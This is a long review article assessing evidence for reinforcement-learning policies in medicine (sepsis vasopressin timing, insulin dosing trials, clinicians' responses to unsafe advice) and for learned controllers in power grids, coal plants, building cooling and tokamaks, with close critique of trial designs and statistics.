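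The Bottom Line gives an example of a score that counts only survival time and death. A patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores 24, and so does one who dies after 44 hours. A patient who dies later than that scores higher than the one who recovered. Even with the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a patient who died after 120 hours would score about 64, three times as much as the patient who recovered in a day.

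This objection applies most directly to the 31-point advantage and to how the program learned the rule. It does not undermine the odds ratio in the same way, which is calculated from deaths. But the odds ratio was also sensitive to the reward. When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the parts of the reward equally, or used two-hour steps, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. A discount factor of 0.95 weakened the association, giving an odds ratio of 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11).

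Murray and colleagues also criticise the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison. One rule started vasopressin only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, far above the 0.25 they suggest as a fairer threshold. Without a test against that threshold, it is unclear whether the policy learned by reinforcement learning is any better than a simple rule that starts vasopressin earlier.

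Randomised trials avoid hidden confounding because chance decides who receives the drug. Murray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of trials of vasopressin and similar drugs that found a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), a small benefit at most and possibly none. They consider the OVISS result larger than expected. However, the rough conversion used for the E-value turns the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 into a risk ratio of 0.90, which is within the trials' interval, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The trials also mainly tested whether to use vasopressin, rather than when to start it. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* (2026) describes a large trial that found no overall survival benefit, but among less severely ill patients, 35.8% died within 90 days with the drug, compared with 46.1% without it. That fits the idea of starting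 early, although a result from one subgroup could easily be due to chance.

Kalimouttou and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They presented the study as a way to develop and validate a rule, listed missing variables such as the source of infection, and called for randomised trials before anyone used the rule at the bedside. They also checked whether their method produced false results. They found no significant link between agreement with the rule and whether patients died in odd- or even-numbered hours, which treatment could not affect, and no benefit from giving everyone vasopressin two hours after shock began. When they added information about hospitals and intensive care units to one dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). Murray and colleagues praise the external validation and the range of these checks.

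OVISS therefore gives a good reason to test earlier vasopressin, but it doesn't establish that the rule would save lives. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that randomises hospitals to start the drug at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 or 0.4. The trial can test whether starting earlier helps, but not whether the learned rule does.

### Recommending only where clinicians disagree

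A policy that departs from clinicians' decisions less often is easier to evaluate. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to treating low blood pressure. From 15,653 intensive care stays, they identified 19 "decision regions", groups of similar patients whom clinicians had treated differently. Their policy recommends fluids, vasopressors, both or neither in those regions and follows usual practice elsewhere.

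When the policy follows usual practice, the ratio π/b is one and the record loses no information. If the policy in the earlier example with 14,000 patients made its own recommendation at only one of the ten decisions, and clinicians agreed with it half the time, about 7,000 records would remain instead of 14.

Zhang and colleagues learned three policies, each with a different reward. The policies' effective sample sizes ranged from 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. They report that earlier attempts with the same database reached a few hundred at most. All three policies also had better estimated values than current practice. However, the method can only choose among treatments that clinicians already use.

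Confounding remains, because clinicians may have treated apparently similar patients differently for reasons missing from the records. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been so ill that no option seemed to help. Gottesman and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their policies, which recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients because almost none of those patients in the records had gone untreated. With only 19 regions, a clinician can read every recommendation and question the advice to withhold treatment before it reaches a patient.

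## Studies with clinicians and patients

Estimates from hospital records can't show what happens when someone acts on a policy's advice. A few teams have tested such advice on real patients, mostly for insulin dosing. In nearly all of these studies, a doctor or the patient could refuse each recommendation. The trials are small, and the strongest probably tested another kind of machine learning rather than reinforcement learning.

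### RL-DITR

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a policy from hospital records and then tested it with patients. Their system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin injections for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. The team built a simulator, called a "patient model", using records from 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai. The model divides each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime, and predicts how glucose will respond to a dose. The policy trained partly on these predictions and partly on the doses clinicians had given, which kept its recommendations within a normal range.

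The patient model's glucose predictions for the next day were wrong by an average of 2.13 mmol/L, or 38 mg/dL. With an error of that size, a patient predicted to be at a safe 100 mg/dL could actually be at 62. RL-DITR has no separate safety cost or limit. Its reward runs from −1 to 1, and every reading below 70 mg/dL scores −1, however low it is.

Wang and colleagues first had RL-DITR and 15 doctors recommend doses for 40 past patients. Three senior endocrinologists reviewed the recommendations without knowing their source and agreed on the doses they would have given. RL-DITR's doses differed from the agreed doses by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors.

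The next stage used patients from a hospital that had not supplied training data. The reviewers preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65% of comparisons. Doctors then assessed 40 new plans at the bedside, and on a second review at least two weeks later they adopted 77.5% of them. All these results measure agreement with expert opinion. If the policy had recommended a better dose than the experts would give, the first test would have counted it as an error.

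The final stage was a five-day trial with 16 inpatients in 2022. Doctors reviewed the insulin plan twice a day and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Between the first and last 24 hours, mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below range hardly changed, going from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe low glucose, meaning a reading below 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL) or an episode that required another person's help.

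Wang and colleagues' trial of RL-DITR had no control group, and the patients were in hospital specifically to lower their glucose. To calculate the sample size, the researchers assumed that clinicians adjusting insulin themselves would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, from a starting point of 11 mmol/L. Mean glucose fell by the same amount in the trial, so the result gives no reason to think that RL-DITR did better than ordinary care.

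The absence of severe low glucose in 16 patients is weak evidence of safety. The exact calculation behind the rule of three, (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05, gives a 95% upper confidence limit of p = 17%, so the result is compatible with severe low glucose in up to about one patient in six over five days.

### The iNCDSS trial

Researchers from the same hospital department later published a much stronger trial. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomized 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, 75 patients received insulin doses recommended by the iNCDSS system and confirmed by a doctor. Senior endocrinologists chose the doses for the other 74.

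| Measure | iNCDSS | Senior doctors | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 points (−2.8 to 2.4) |
| Time from 54 to 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Time below 54 mg/dL (median) | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.2 points (−0.9 to 0.4) |
| Patients with severe low glucose | 0 | 0 | – |

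Ying and colleagues decided in advance to count iNCDSS as non-inferior if the interval ruled out a loss of more than 6 percentage points of time in range. It met that test because the interval's lower end was a loss of 2.7 points, or about 39 minutes a day. The interval also includes zero, so the trial does not show that iNCDSS was better than the doctors.

Ying and colleagues never mention reinforcement learning. They refer to *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) for the system's development. The best model in that paper was XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Through supervised learning, this model learned to predict doses from 38,406 recorded examples, whereas RL-DITR also searched for doses that would earn more reward. The two projects share several researchers, but Ying and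 colleagues do not cite RL-DITR, and the iNCDSS trial began almost nine months before the RL-DITR trial.

The iNCDSS trial is therefore good evidence for machine-learned insulin advice, but probably not for reinforcement learning. In an earlier pilot by Chen and colleagues, 23 patients used iNCDSS for a week, and daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L. This fall was larger than in the RL-DITR trial, but two small trials without control groups cannot establish which system is better. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, warns that the label "AI-assisted" covers many different methods.

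None of the 75 patients had severe low glucose, which puts the upper bound on the true rate at 3.9% per five-day stay. If iNCDSS caused severe low glucose in 2% of patients, a trial of this size would have a 22% chance of finding no cases. The count also relied on finger-prick tests before meals and at bedtime, so it could have missed a drop in glucose at 3 a.m. unless the patient needed help.

Continuous sensors, whose readings the doctors did not use for dosing, fill part of this gap. The intervals in the table rule out an average increase in time spent below 54 mg/dL of more than about 6 minutes a day, or 26 minutes a day between 54 and 70. But one of the 75 patients could still have had a long, dangerous episode without pushing the average past these limits.

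### Other prospective studies

Trials of reinforcement learning in type 1 diabetes have been even smaller. Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, tested a system that advises people who inject their own insulin. High-fat meals require more insulin and meals before exercise require less, but the right adjustment varies between people. The trial's registry entry, *A Learning Algorithm for MDI Individuals With Type 1 Diabetes*, lists 15 participants. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes such systems as emerging research tools, not an established part of care.

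A project at the University of Virginia comes closest to closed-loop use. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning component that gives a "priming" dose of insulin. The component works within AIDANET, an existing automated system, and the aim is to deliver insulin without any input from the wearer. A computer simulation helped the team get FDA permission for a human trial.

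According to BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, the trial planned to enrol 16 people. Everyone would use AIDANET in a hotel for 18 hours with the learned component and 18 hours without it. One of the two groups would also use each version at home for a week. This design can separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the conventional controller, which the RL-DITR trial could not do. In *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, UVA Health invites adults to join a further study lasting about nine weeks.

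The same university has also tested an insulin adviser that it does not describe as reinforcement learning. UVA School of Medicine's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports a 16-week randomised trial with 30 people. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% in the group that received weekly dose recommendations, and from 50.2% to 55.3% in the group that adjusted doses from their own glucose checks. A reinforcement learning adviser would need to improve on results like these to justify its extra complexity.

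Researchers planned to test the AI Clinician, a decision support system for sepsis, in shadow mode at two National Health Service trusts in England and then show its recommendations to clinicians, according to Veeva's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2*, a real-time study in intensive care, gives a target of 64 participants and a planned finish in June 2023. The entry was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, still calls for prospective evaluation of such policies before deployment.

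A randomised trial of another sepsis tool, which did not use reinforcement learning, shows that better decisions may not produce a measurable benefit. Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, reports that 82.9% of physicians with the tool followed a standard treatment protocol, compared with 70.1% without it. The tool had no significant effect on intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days. But the trial included only 301 patients, and reliably detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 16% would take about 1,400 in each group.

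No outcome trial appears to have tested a learned ventilator policy. The evidence for these policies still consists mainly of estimates from patient records, like those for VentAI.

Reinforcement learning has advanced faster in applications where a bad recommendation does little harm. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of a system that encourages physical activity. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system that adjusts pelvic-floor training after prostate surgery, for example by adding 15 minutes of exercise. The system occasionally tries an option other than the one it rates best, which would be much harder to justify when dosing insulin. In 16 patients, the median number of leaks fell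 from seven to four a day over three months, but the study had no control group, and incontinence often improves in the months after surgery.

### How doctors respond to unsafe advice

Doctors in the iNCDSS trial adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. The advice may have been good, or the doctors may have stopped checking it carefully. The trial did not include deliberately bad advice, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

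In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive care doctors to treat six simulated sepsis patients each, using a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, with a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system, and could then change their choices. They also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe, with doses far too high or too low.

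The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes cases where a doctor asked for a second opinion without stopping the treatment. A second opinion would probably have prevented the error, as long as a senior colleague was available in time.

In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the treatment then agreed to let it go ahead. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

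A safeguard that stops 83% of unsafe actions cuts their number about sixfold, or about twelvefold if every request for help succeeds. That is useful but far from what the strictest safety targets require. If ten of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors responding at these rates would stop about eight of them, but also 287 of the 990 safe ones. Not all of those 287 decisions would be mistakes, because experts often disagree about the best dose in sepsis.

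On a real ward, doctors might catch fewer errors than they did in Festor and colleagues' experiment. The researchers acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made unsafe advice easier to spot. The doctors also had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors had frequent reminders to be careful, and they might be less alert after hundreds of good ones. But doctors on a ward can watch the patient's response and correct a bad dose later, which the experiment did not allow.

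Developers often propose showing doctors the reasons for a recommendation so that they can spot errors. In the simulated ward, the screen displayed four kinds of explanation, including the measurements that had most influenced the advice and the predicted change in mortality. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. But most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself, and there was no clear increase for the explanations. The study was too small to rule out a modest increase.

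An earlier experiment, reported in Nagendran, Festor and colleagues' *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), tested whether explanations changed doctors' decisions. In it, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients described on a computer, and some cases came with recommendations from the AI Clinician. Doctors who saw a recommendation gave fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres per hour from those of doctors who received no advice. Adding an explanation did not meaningfully change this difference, which averaged 85. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not predict whether they followed the advice.

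That experiment tested one simple kind of explanation and did not test whether explanations help doctors reject dangerous doses. Even so, neither study justifies relying on explanations as a safeguard. A fixed limit on each dose would be easier to test, but it would catch only errors that are dangerous for every patient.

### Moving from advice to closed-loop control

Wang and colleagues call RL-DITR a "closed-loop" tool because it updates its plans from patient data. In their trial, however, doctors had to approve each plan, so the tool's role was advisory. The results reflect the policy and the doctors together. Doctors did not adopt about a tenth of the recommendations, and if these included the most dangerous doses, the trial does not show what those doses would have done.

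A doctor's intervention also changes which situations an advisory trial tests. After a doctor replaces an excessive insulin dose, the policy makes its next decision for a patient whose glucose is under control. Without the doctor, the policy would have to respond to the low glucose it had caused, which the trial may never have tested. Doctors can also act on information the software lacks, such as a patient's plan to skip dinner.

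Closed-loop control of a pump involves many more decisions. Suppose a policy makes an unsafe recommendation once in 1,000 decisions. With two decisions a day, that happens about every 500 days for each patient. If doctors stop 83% of these errors, one reaches the patient about every eight years. At 288 decisions a day with no doctor checking them, an unsafe dose would reach the patient about every three and a half days.

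A single pump dose is usually much smaller than an injection, and the controller can start to correct a mistake five minutes later, so closed-loop use is not always more dangerous. Its greatest danger is a repeated error, such as a series of small overdoses caused by a faulty sensor. A trial with two doctor-approved decisions a day would not test for this kind of failure.

### Rare harm, other hospitals and new versions

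A randomised trial can show whether a system improves common outcomes, such as time in range, in the kind of patients the trial enrolled. Detecting rare harm requires far more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in severe low glucose from 1% to 2% of patients, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group, roughly 30 times as many as in the iNCDSS trial. Monitoring after release can cover more patients, but without random assignment it is harder to tell whether the software caused the harm.

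A trial cannot guarantee that a system will work in other hospitals. Both insulin trials took place on Shanghai endocrinology wards that provided standard meals. They excluded people due for surgery, and the iNCDSS trial also excluded those with serious infections or severe kidney disease. Illness and surgery can change insulin needs quickly, so dosing errors may be most likely in the excluded patients. RL-DITR's training data also left out patients taking glucocorticoids, which raise glucose.

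Medical software can perform poorly in a new setting. The 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system that does not use reinforcement learning. Independent researchers found that it identified only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. A treatment policy could have the same problem, and local clinicians would need to recognise its bad advice.

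A software update raises a similar problem even in the original hospital. If a new version of iNCDSS changed 1% of doses, about eight of the trial's 760 recommendations would differ. Developers could find those eight by running the new version on the trial's records, but the records would not show how the patients would have responded to the new doses. Retraining can change far more. Gottesman and colleagues found that their relearned sepsis policies differed from the original on most treatment choices. Regulators therefore need rules for which updates require new evidence.

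## Learned controllers in live grids and industrial plants

Learned controllers have run by themselves on commercial cooling plants and an experimental fusion device, and developers have tested one in coal-fired power stations. There is less public evidence for power grids. In the best-documented project in a grid control centre, the developers calculated what the controller's actions would have done but do not report that anyone carried them out.

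### The Jiangsu voltage agent

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a reinforcement learning controller installed in November 2019 at Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of China's State Grid. Every five minutes, the software read the state of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power plants. It then produced a voltage setting for each plant in less than 20 milliseconds. The aim was to reduce the energy lost in the lines while keeping voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 per unit and every line within its rating.

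Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. The controller found valid settings for 99.41% of them and cut line losses by an average of 3.64%. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage started outside the permitted band. The controller's settings corrected every violation in 1,014 of those and reduced the violations in the other five.

These figures come from a power-flow program, which calculated the voltages and losses that would have followed each proposed action. Diao and colleagues describe the evidence as "numerical simulations" and never report that a power plant changed its voltage in response. They also mention a separate pilot, then under way, in which a learned controller would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone in closed loop. That suggests the main system was not yet acting by itself.

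*Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), a slide deck by two members of the same research group, describes a design in which the software suggests an action and predicts its effect, and a supervisor verifies the action before it reaches the grid. Shi and Wang expected the software to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of an automated operating system in the long term.

No results from the closed-loop pilot appear to have been published. In 2024, Di Shi, who worked on both projects, still described practical deployment as "nascent" in the simulation study that Shi and colleagues carried out with ISO New England.

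### What shadow mode can test

The Jiangsu trial was in effect a shadow-mode test, in which a controller runs on live data while its actions are recorded but not carried out. Such a test exposes the controller to real readings and the control room's timetable without putting customers at risk.

It can also reveal problems that are not visible in a high average score. The controller failed to find valid settings for about 43 of the 7,249 snapshots. At that rate, a controller acting every five minutes would fail about once every 14 hours. Voltage violations remained in at most five of the 43 cases, and Diao and colleagues do not explain the others. Before letting the controller act, operators would need to know what happened in those cases and what it would do next.

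The trial's 7,249 snapshots also cover only about 60% of the six weeks, since one snapshot every five minutes would give about 12,000. The team used snapshots for which the power-flow calculation reached a solution, which may explain part of the gap. These calculations are more likely to fail when a grid is under severe strain, so the missing snapshots may include some of the hardest cases.

The split between training and test data was weak too. The team made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. With even one extra copy of each, about 80% of the test snapshots would have had an exact duplicate in the training set. Training on December and testing on January would have been a harder test. The team also retrained its models twice a week and used whichever performed best, so no single version was tested for long during the six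 weeks.

Diao and colleagues compared line losses with their level before the proposed action, not with the result of an optimal power flow calculation. Conventional software may therefore have been able to achieve some of the 3.64% reduction. The calculations also checked limits only on the network as it stood, so the results don't show whether it would stay within limits after losing any single component (N-1 security).

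Even in a well-designed shadow trial, the controller is never exposed to the consequences of its own actions, and the same is true of a trial in which doctors replace bad doses. If the controller proposes too high a voltage, the operators keep their own setting and the next snapshot shows a healthy grid. As a cautious next step, operators could carry out selected proposals and compare the measured voltages with the predicted ones. This would test the grid model while a person could still refuse any action.

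### AI voltage control in Nagano

The Japanese utility Chubu Electric Power Grid has gone further with a different kind of machine learning. Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026), who all work for the utility, report in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* that its system has been in service in the Nagano region since 16 May 2023. They presented the paper through CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers.

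Nagano's grid carries large amounts of power over long distances, and solar panels have made its voltage fluctuate more. Under the old method, engineers chose generator voltages in advance to suit the most severe conditions. Those settings changed little, so transformers and reactive power equipment made most of the adjustments, which increased their wear. Generators could make some of these adjustments, but operators found it hard to choose the right voltages as conditions changed.

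The utility calculated the best equipment settings for the conditions in a year of grid records. It then trained AI models to reproduce those settings from the grid data. In service, the models produce settings from live data to help operators control the voltage.

This is supervised learning rather than trial and error, because the training data include the right answer for each case. Engineers can measure how far each output is from the calculated optimum and inspect the optimisation program that produced the training examples. Errors are harder to find in a reinforcement learning policy, which has no such set of correct answers to check against. However, a model trained this way can at best match the optimisation program, and it may do badly in conditions that did not occur during that year.

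Fukuzawa and colleagues conclude that operators can achieve optimal voltage control with the system's help. Their experience is good evidence that a control room can use advice from a neural network or similar model for years, but it does not show that a grid can safely run a controller that learned by trial and error.

### Coal plants and gas turbines

Reinforcement learning has been tested more directly inside power stations. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) report deploying a system to improve how coal-fired plants burn their fuel at four large plants in China. They trained it only on plant records, so it did not have to experiment on a working boiler. They first used the records to build a simulator of the combustion process, which then helped train the policy.

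Su and colleagues report that DeepThermal's developers used one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors, and that the system optimised about 100 control variables in the tests. The developers treated the task as a constrained Markov decision process and solved it with a Lagrangian method. This makes DeepThermal the only deployment in the review's list that explicitly uses safe reinforcement learning. A Lagrangian method only encourages a policy to respect its limits, so it does not replace a boiler's own protection equipment.

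Each test lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. Combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% at three levels of plant output, all within about an hour. A 0.5% improvement, if it lasted, would save about 10,000 tonnes of coal a year at a plant that burns two million tonnes.

The tests were too short to show that it would. They also compared efficiency with its value at the start of each test, so a change in the coal or the weather could account for part of the gain. They are even weaker evidence of safety. By the rule of three, three 1.5-hour tests without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about two every three hours. The plants may have used the system for much longer, but the published figures do not cover that use. Su and colleagues do not record whether plant staff approved each change.

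Their review includes a gas turbine tuner that Siemens Energy and Dubai's electricity and water authority developed in 2019. It uses reinforcement learning and a detailed computer model of the turbine to adjust the turbine's temperature and reduce emissions, and it runs on four turbines. According to the review, planned upgrades are expected to reduce outages by about 25%.

### Commercial cooling

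The strongest comparison with an existing controller comes from air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a company that supplies building controls. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the existing one at one cooling plant and 13% less at another.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the 9% saving came from a university campus and the 13% saving from a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The controller screened the available actions and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tried one whose effect was uncertain. Both experiments were A/B tests against Trane's existing controllers. A single plant cannot run two controllers at once, so such a test has to switch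 between them, which makes a change in the weather less likely to explain the saving than in a simple before-and-after comparison.

The learned controller also met the comfort limits about as often as Trane's controllers did. This comparison is a more useful result than passing an arbitrary safety threshold, because it shows what occupants would have experienced otherwise. But the developers describe meeting constraints as one of their main difficulties, along with evaluation and learning from past records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that two field experiments are not a broad, lasting rollout.

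The experiments built on an earlier system for Google's data centres. According to Su and colleagues, that system read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effects of possible cooling actions and chose the most efficient combination within safety limits. A local control system verified the actions before carrying them out. Researchers often cite the earlier system as a success for reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it, because no public primary source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

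Some reports claim much larger savings with less evidence. Su and colleagues report that learned controllers cut spending on heating, ventilation and air conditioning by 54% in a commercial building in northern Europe without reducing comfort. They don't mention a comparison building or a comparison period under the old controller. Spending also depends on energy prices, so the figure is hard to compare with the 9% and 13% energy savings.

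### Tokamak plasmas

A tokamak is an experimental fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, away from its walls. Controlling the plasma is difficult because many magnetic coils affect it at once, and the controller has to adjust them thousands of times a second, too often for an operator to approve each adjustment.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a controller that commanded a tokamak's full set of control coils. DeepMind worked with the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs the tokamak. According to *Plasma Control*, a review of control methods, the policy learned in a simulator before the team converted it into a program fast enough for the real machine. The controller produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

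This is a clear case of a policy moving from a simulator to a real machine with full authority over its actuators. The experiments show that the policy could perform demanding tasks, but because each run lasts only seconds, they don't show how often it would fail over a year of continuous use.

Other teams have continued this research. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a disturbance that can end a plasma run. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) studied how to shut a plasma down safely on the same Swiss device.

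### Why these controllers worked outside the simulator

Learned controllers are easier to supervise on slow equipment, but they can also work on fast equipment such as the tokamak, where an accurate simulator and short, repeatable experiments compensated for the speed. The table compares the conditions in each plant with those on a power grid.

| Setting | How the controller could learn | Time to notice a mistake | Likely harm from a failure | What limits the harm |
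|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cooling | Plant records and live use | Minutes to hours | Wasted energy, uncomfortable rooms | Existing building controls can take over |
| Coal-fired boiler | Records and a learned simulator | Minutes | Poor combustion, emissions, a shutdown | Separate boiler protection |
| Tokamak | Physics simulator | Milliseconds | A lost experiment, possible damage | Short runs and machine protection |
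| Grid voltage | Network model and grid records | Seconds to minutes | Disconnections that may spread | Protection relays, which may spread the failure |

A good model matters most when the controller cannot practise on the real equipment. Physicists can calculate how a coil's current affects the magnetic field around a plasma. A boiler is harder to describe with equations, but years of sensor records show how it responds to ordinary adjustments. The records help less with settings that plant staff never tried, which is a reason to keep the policy close to past practice.

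A cooling controller can also correct its mistakes. If a room gets too warm, the controller can cool it again, usually with no lasting harm. Insulin dosing is also slow, but mistakes are harder to correct because a pump cannot take back a dose.

The grid differs most from an industrial plant in what happens after its protection equipment acts. A boiler's protection system usually ends the danger by shutting the boiler down, although the plant loses output. But when a grid relay disconnects a line or generator, the rest of the network has to carry the load or control the voltage without it, which can trigger further disconnections, as in the Iberian blackout. Independent protection therefore limits damage to grid equipment but does not necessarily prevent a blackout.

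### Grid uses that do not suit reinforcement learning now

Su and colleagues list four kinds of grid use for which they consider safe reinforcement learning unsuitable at present.

| Use | Reason |
|---|---|
| Relay protection and emergency control | Training cannot cover every fault, and the response may come too late |
| Core dispatch | A policy may occasionally break a constraint, while optimal power flow and model predictive control give firmer assurance |
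| Systems with well-known parameters and accurate models | Conventional methods are usually more efficient and reliable |
| Tasks with scarce or unreliable data, such as operation in extreme weather | The records do not cover enough of the conditions a policy might meet |

The case against learned control is clearest for relay protection, because existing relays leave little room for improvement and a learned policy would add uncertainty. For core dispatch, the case depends more on how much authority the policy has. A policy that only suggests a starting point for an optimal power flow program could save time, and the program would still enforce the limits.

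Accurate models make it easier to train a policy, but they make conventional methods more competitive too. This leaves reinforcement learning with tasks where engineers have a usable simulator or plenty of records but still struggle to calculate good actions quickly, such as cooling a large building with many chillers or switching substations.

Some of the uses that the review recommends are less convincing, such as restoring power after a blackout, where a policy might find a good order for reconnecting equipment. Major blackouts are rare and often follow extreme weather, so data on restoration is scarce, and the review gives scarce data as a reason to avoid reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that research on restoration is limited and needs to deal better with rare events.

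The review recommends starting with small, low-risk pilots in buildings, microgrids and demand response, in which customers shift their electricity use to ease pressure on the grid. Developers would then move to regional grids and finally to critical tasks such as frequency stability. The review suggests measuring the violation rate, the worst violation and the time taken to act, but it sets no thresholds for moving from one stage to the next. A grid operator could not infer from a year of success in a building how a policy would behave after a generator fails.

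Live grids also pose practical problems that a better policy cannot solve. Commands can arrive late or get lost, and equipment can fail to follow them. Su and colleagues recommend that equipment confirm each command and that software compare the expected result with the measured one, raising an alarm or switching to backup equipment if they differ. Staff must also update fixed safety rules as the network changes, or a shield that was correct at installation may become wrong.

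### What grid operators let AI do in 2026

Public statements from grid operators are more cautious than the research. PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 US states, held a meeting on AI in October 2026. Its chief strategy officer wrote afterwards in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026). Khan said that operators' discretion mattered more than ever and that AI should give them better information and more time.

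Khan's list of uses includes forecasting, planning equipment outages, checking the condition of transformers and training operators. PJM already uses a tool from Google's Tapestry project to review applications from new power plants, for example by checking whether a developer has the right to use a site. If the tool makes a mistake, staff can correct it before anything connects to the grid.

PJM is cautious even though it is familiar with reinforcement learning. Le Xie, who co-wrote the review with Su, sits on PJM's board and gave the meeting's opening speech. He called for "responsible optimism" and asked how the industry could balance risk and value when reliability is not negotiable.

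Other US projects also focus on planning and advice. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Such funding could lead to systems with more authority, but it does not show that operators have granted that authority.

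Poor records may limit utilities' wider use of AI. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit limit further deployment. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. A shadow-mode trial needs that record because engineers have to compare each proposed action with the data available at the time.

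In China, a State Grid company in Jiaxing has tested an AI model called Qihang as an assistant to dispatchers in the city of Pinghu, who still make the decisions. China Daily (2025) quotes a dispatcher as saying that the model cut the time to find information by 30% and made handling critical operations more than 40% more efficient. These figures come from the company.

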